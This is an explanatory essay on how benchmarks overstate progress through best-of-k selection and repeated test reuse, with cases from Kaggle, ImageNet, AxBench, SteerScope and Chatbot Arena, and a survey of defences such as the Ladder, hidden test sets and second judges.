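A researcher can overfit to test items without tuning anything, by training k equally good versions of a method and reporting the highest score. If the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best score will exceed the true value by roughly s√(2 ln k) on average. This approximation is too high for small k, but Teichroew (1956) gave precise values for up to 20 draws in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*. The last column below uses s = 0.021, the noise Chanin measured in SAEBench's TPP metric with 50 latents deleted.

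| Versions (k) | √(2 ln k) | Expected best, in units of s | Expected gain if s = 0.021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 0.053 |

The SAE that Chanin tested had an average TPP score of 0.094. The best of 20 equally good SAEs would score about 0.133 by chance, an apparent improvement of 42 per cent. If that SAE were evaluated again with a new seed, its expected score would be 0.094 again. Most of this bias comes from the first few SAEs compared, and going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.014.

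Real versions usually differ somewhat in quality. If their true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, picking the highest score still gives an apparent gain, but part of it is real:

real share of the gain = τ² / (τ² + s²)

When the versions differ by as much as the noise (τ = s), half of the gain would remain on a new test. The share is probably much smaller for close variants of one SAE design, since the training seed determined which variant scored best on many of Chanin's metrics.

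### Reusing the same test set

In that example, the researcher had made all her versions before she saw any scores. Usually researchers see a score, change the method and try again, which can make the bias much larger. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analysed both cases for classifiers that contestants submit to a leaderboard.

If contestants fix k classifiers in advance and the test set has n items, the chance that any measured error rate is wrong by more than ε is at most

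2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 classifiers and 4,000 items, there is a 95 per cent chance that every measured error rate is within 3.6 percentage points of its true value. For k classifiers and n items, this margin scales as √(log k / n). It grows slowly as classifiers are added, so one test set can be used to evaluate a great many of them.

That guarantee fails when contestants use earlier scores to choose their next entry. In Blum and Hardt's example, a contestant submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are hidden, keeps the sets that get more than half the questions right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The apparent improvement grows with √(k/n), much faster than before. In a simulation with 12,000 questions,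 the final entry scored much better than chance on the 4,000 used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

The Ladder limits this overfitting by publishing a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so contestants learn nothing from small lucky gains. With k entries and n test examples, the worst-case error scales with the cube root of log(kn)/n, so it grows very slowly as entries are added.

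Blum and Hardt also reran a real contest, with 1,785 submissions, under the Ladder's rule. The ranking hardly changed, because contestants had overfitted very little. Blum and Hardt suggest that many people already follow something like the Ladder by asking only whether their latest version is clearly better than their previous best.

### Mostly reassuring results from new test data

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether a decade of reuse had led to overfitting on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They collected new test images for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

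The order of the classifiers barely changed, however. The best on CIFAR-10 stayed first. The best on ImageNet came third, but its accuracy of 72.2 per cent was the same as the new leader's. On CIFAR-10, the relationship between the two scores was approximately

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

An improvement from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy on the old images corresponded to one from 79.4 to 87.9 per cent on the new ones. Later classifiers' advantage thus grew on the new images, whereas it should have shrunk if they had mainly been fitting the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. With only the easiest images they had collected, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

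Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, allows a cleaner test. It randomly splits each test set into a public part, which produces the scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the most popular contests scored by accuracy, some with tens of thousands of submissions, any overfitting among the top entries was about 1 percentage point or less.

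Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. The other four had very small test sets, such as 90 public items, or brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that 10,000 test examples is a reasonable minimum. Individual entries can still overfit, as in the Higgs contest. For this reason, *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, uses the private scores.

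### Why small suites may do worse

Interpretability and safety suites have small test sets. MIB's multiple-choice test sets have 50 questions each, and TOFU's two-author task has 40. For a method that answers half the questions correctly, the standard deviation of its accuracy is about 7 percentage points with 50 questions and 0.5 with 10,000. The best of 20 equally good methods would therefore score about 13 points above its true accuracy by luck with 50 questions, and 0.9 points above it with 10,000. These gains would be smaller for versions of one method, which tend to make the same mistakes.

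A test can also be smaller than its number of answers suggests. AxBench has five test answers per concept, but all five depend on the same steering direction and label. Doubling the answers would give little evidence of how a method does on other concepts, just as adding recordings from the same seven people would not have shown how a classifier did on an eighth.

On Kaggle, the private score also comes from answers that contestants' methods could not influence. When an LLM judge scores both the public and private parts of a test, a method that has learned to produce outputs that the judge rates highly does well on both. The gap between the two scores would then be close to zero, however badly the method had overfitted to the judge.

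There is also usually no record of how often researchers have used these test sets. Kaggle logs every submission, but anyone can run AxBench on their own computer a hundred times and publish one result. But far fewer people use these suites than use ImageNet, so they have probably had much less repeated testing.

### SteerScope

The most direct test of overfitting to an interpretability suite is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. It reruns 23 steering methods, including two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, plus a control that uses DiffMean with shuffled labels. AxBench gives each answer one score based on concept, relevance and fluency. SteerScope has 15 metrics:

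- one for how strongly the concept appears in the answers;
- eleven for side effects, covering relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones;
- one for whether steering still works in other languages;
- two for how much a method depends on the amount and choice of training data.

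Yang and colleagues summarise the side effects in a composite score. They measure how much each of the eleven side-effect metrics worsens compared with the unsteered model, as a share of that metric's range, and average the results. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10 per cent of their range.

A-PSR, which imitates a prompt's effect on activations, had beaten prompting on AxBench. In SteerScope, it raised the concept rating (maximum 2) by 1.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation-based method at any strength, including A-PSR, both expressed the concept more strongly than prompting and had fewer side effects overall.

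The language test gives a fuller comparison. It uses 50 concepts and the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The first three columns below are for English. The last column is the average gain in AxBench's score in the other four languages, divided by the gain in English.

| Model and method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Gain in AxBench's score | Share kept in other languages |
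|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.844 | 1.003 |
| 2B, LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.798 | 0.921 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.947 | 0.916 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.084 | 0.038 | 1.028 | 0.951 |
| 9B, LoRA | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.690 | 0.942 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 1.180 | 0.961 |

A-PSR kept its lead on AxBench's own score in the four other languages, gaining 0.867 on the smaller model and 1.134 on the larger, compared with 0.846 and 0.978 for prompting. This is evidence that A-PSR had not merely fitted AxBench's English requests. HyperSteer did much worse, keeping 57 per cent of its gain on the smaller model and 76 per cent on the larger. It expressed the concept as strongly as before, but its answers became less relevant and less fluent.

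Most of the damage from A-PSR is evidently in side effects that AxBench doesn't measure. AxBench covers two of the eleven, relevance and fluency. Based on the losses in the language test, these two account for only about a quarter of A-PSR's composite on the smaller model and a ninth on the larger. This estimate is rough because the composite covers more concepts than that test. Someone who chooses a steering strength by AxBench's score has no reason to avoid the damage on the other nine metrics.

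With most adjustable methods, stronger steering brought more side effects, so a method designed without AxBench might have had the same problem as A-PSR. The problem therefore doesn't show that A-PSR's developers overfitted to AxBench.

### How far the SteerScope result goes

The composite arbitrarily gives all eleven side effects equal weight. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects with each set. When every set of weights was equally likely, the answer was no in more than 99.8 per cent of draws on either model. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89 per cent on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger. The result would therefore matter less to a user who cares about only one or two side effects.

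Even with equal weights, prompting didn't beat A-PSR outright, because A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly, though with more side effects. The choice between them depends on what the user needs. Yang and colleagues say activation steering remains useful because its adjustable strength allows strong effects. But a fixed prompt that tells the model to mention the concept even if it makes no sense raised the concept rating by 1.453 on the larger model in the English test, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.410. The prompt's answers were much less relevant, and its gain in AxBench's score was lower, at 0.985.

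SteerScope also reuses much of AxBench. The 500 concepts come from the same source, both models are from the Gemma 2 family, and GPT-4o-mini still judges concept, relevance and fluency. Six of the 15 metrics depend on its ratings. The new suite can therefore show what AxBench's score misses, but not whether methods have overfitted to AxBench's concepts, models or judge. The training data is less closely tied to the judge than before, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training examples and steering prompts, while in AxBench GPT-4o-mini both wrote and rated.

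The baselines have a similar limitation, because rerunning one with old settings can leave it nearly as outdated as a copied score. Yang and colleagues retrained LoRA instead of copying its score, but they adapted only four layers, as AxBench had. The much stronger version from November 2026 adapted every layer.

### Fixed lists of attacks

An incomplete list matters more when a suite tests a defence, because an attacker can look for the attacks it omits. A steering suite that omits a good baseline also gives a wrong ranking, but only by accident. Developers have repeatedly tuned defences to known attacks, and those defences then failed against attackers who adapted to them. This happened with unlearning methods designed to resist relearning.

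Adding each newly successful attack to the suite helps, but developers can then tune to the longer suite. Testing on a second benchmark may not help, because Thaker and colleagues found that many unlearning benchmarks share properties that make progress on them misleading.

A stricter test gives skilled people full knowledge of the defence and a fixed amount of time to defeat it. The labour is expensive, and the results depend on who does the testing, so scores from different teams are hard to compare. A suite can first use its fixed list to reject weak defences, then save this test for the ones that pass.

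### Publishing only the best entry

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, collects new questions every day from users, who vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Nobody can memorise the questions in advance, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

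They entered two identical copies of a model to show that luck alone could matter. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Their simulations suggested much larger gains from picking the best of many versions, though the paper gives inconsistent sizes for them, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that these numbers came from an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the bias disappears as users cast new votes on the published model. It also pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped.

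Arena is probably right that luck alone has a modest effect, although 17 points was enough to pass four models. The intervals for the identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are 95 per cent intervals. The best-of-k calculation then gives a gain of about 21 points for the best of 27 identical copies, and the gain would shrink with more votes. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the versions, and much of such a gain would remain after new votes.

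A model can suit voters' tastes without being better elsewhere, and new votes don't correct for this. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did much worse there. Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. With the most data, the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but there was limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this test doesn't show what would happen on the live site, because it has only 500 fixed questions and uses an LLM judge.

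On a public interpretability suite, researchers can select results in the same way without a private arrangement.

### Defences and what they cost

Hidden test data make tuning to the items harder, but someone has to keep the data secret and run the evaluations. Private sets also tend to be small. The search benchmark *MS MARCO* (2021) had 5,793 public queries but used only 45 private ones to check its leaderboard for overfitting. The top public entry had an average rank of third or fourth on the private queries, depending on the metric, but these ranks were much less certain because there were so few queries. Hidden items also do not protect against overfitting to a known judge.

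Submission limits slow repeated tuning, but they also slow honest work, and teams can evade them with extra accounts. Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting that they question whether such limits make results more reliable. Singh and colleagues propose allowing teams at most three private versions at a time and not letting them withdraw scores. Barring withdrawals takes organisers little work and lets readers see how many versions a team tried, but it may make teams reluctant to enter unfinished methods.

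The Ladder allows unlimited entries but hides small real improvements. One version sets its margin at the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by √n. If two methods disagree on a fifth of 50 questions, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so a new method has to answer four more questions correctly before its score changes. With 10,000 questions, the margin is under half a point. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the Ladder can reveal too much about a small test set. It proposed adding randomness to the published score, which makes each score less precise.

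At AxBench's prices, training examples for 500 new concepts would cost less than $5. Retraining every method that learns each concept separately, including the baselines, would cost more. Scores may also differ because the new concepts are harder, as the new ImageNet images were, so maintainers should compare how the methods rank before comparing their scores.

Using several metrics reduces the blind spots but takes much more compute. Yang and colleagues ran their slower side-effect tests on only 50 of the 500 concepts and full fine-tuning on only 20. More metrics also give authors more chances to find one that favours their method. Among 15 independent metrics with equal noise, the luckiest result would be about 1.7 standard deviations too high, so benchmark designers should state in advance which metrics decide the ranking.

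A second judge helps detect overfitting to the first. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) rescored 12 held-out tasks with a judge from another model family and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges, so the improvement did not depend on the original judges' model family. Rescoring adds another round of judging, and two judges can still share the same errors. Having the judge write its own answer before it sees the one it rates also has limits, since in the *Commit-first* experiments this made results worse on a task the judge couldn't solve.

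Rotating the baselines makes it harder to design a method around one weak baseline. Maintainers could change a baseline's settings each year, or keep one baseline or attack secret until all the entries are in. They would then have to tune the new baselines and rerun older methods against them, and authors would not know before submitting whether their method beats every baseline.
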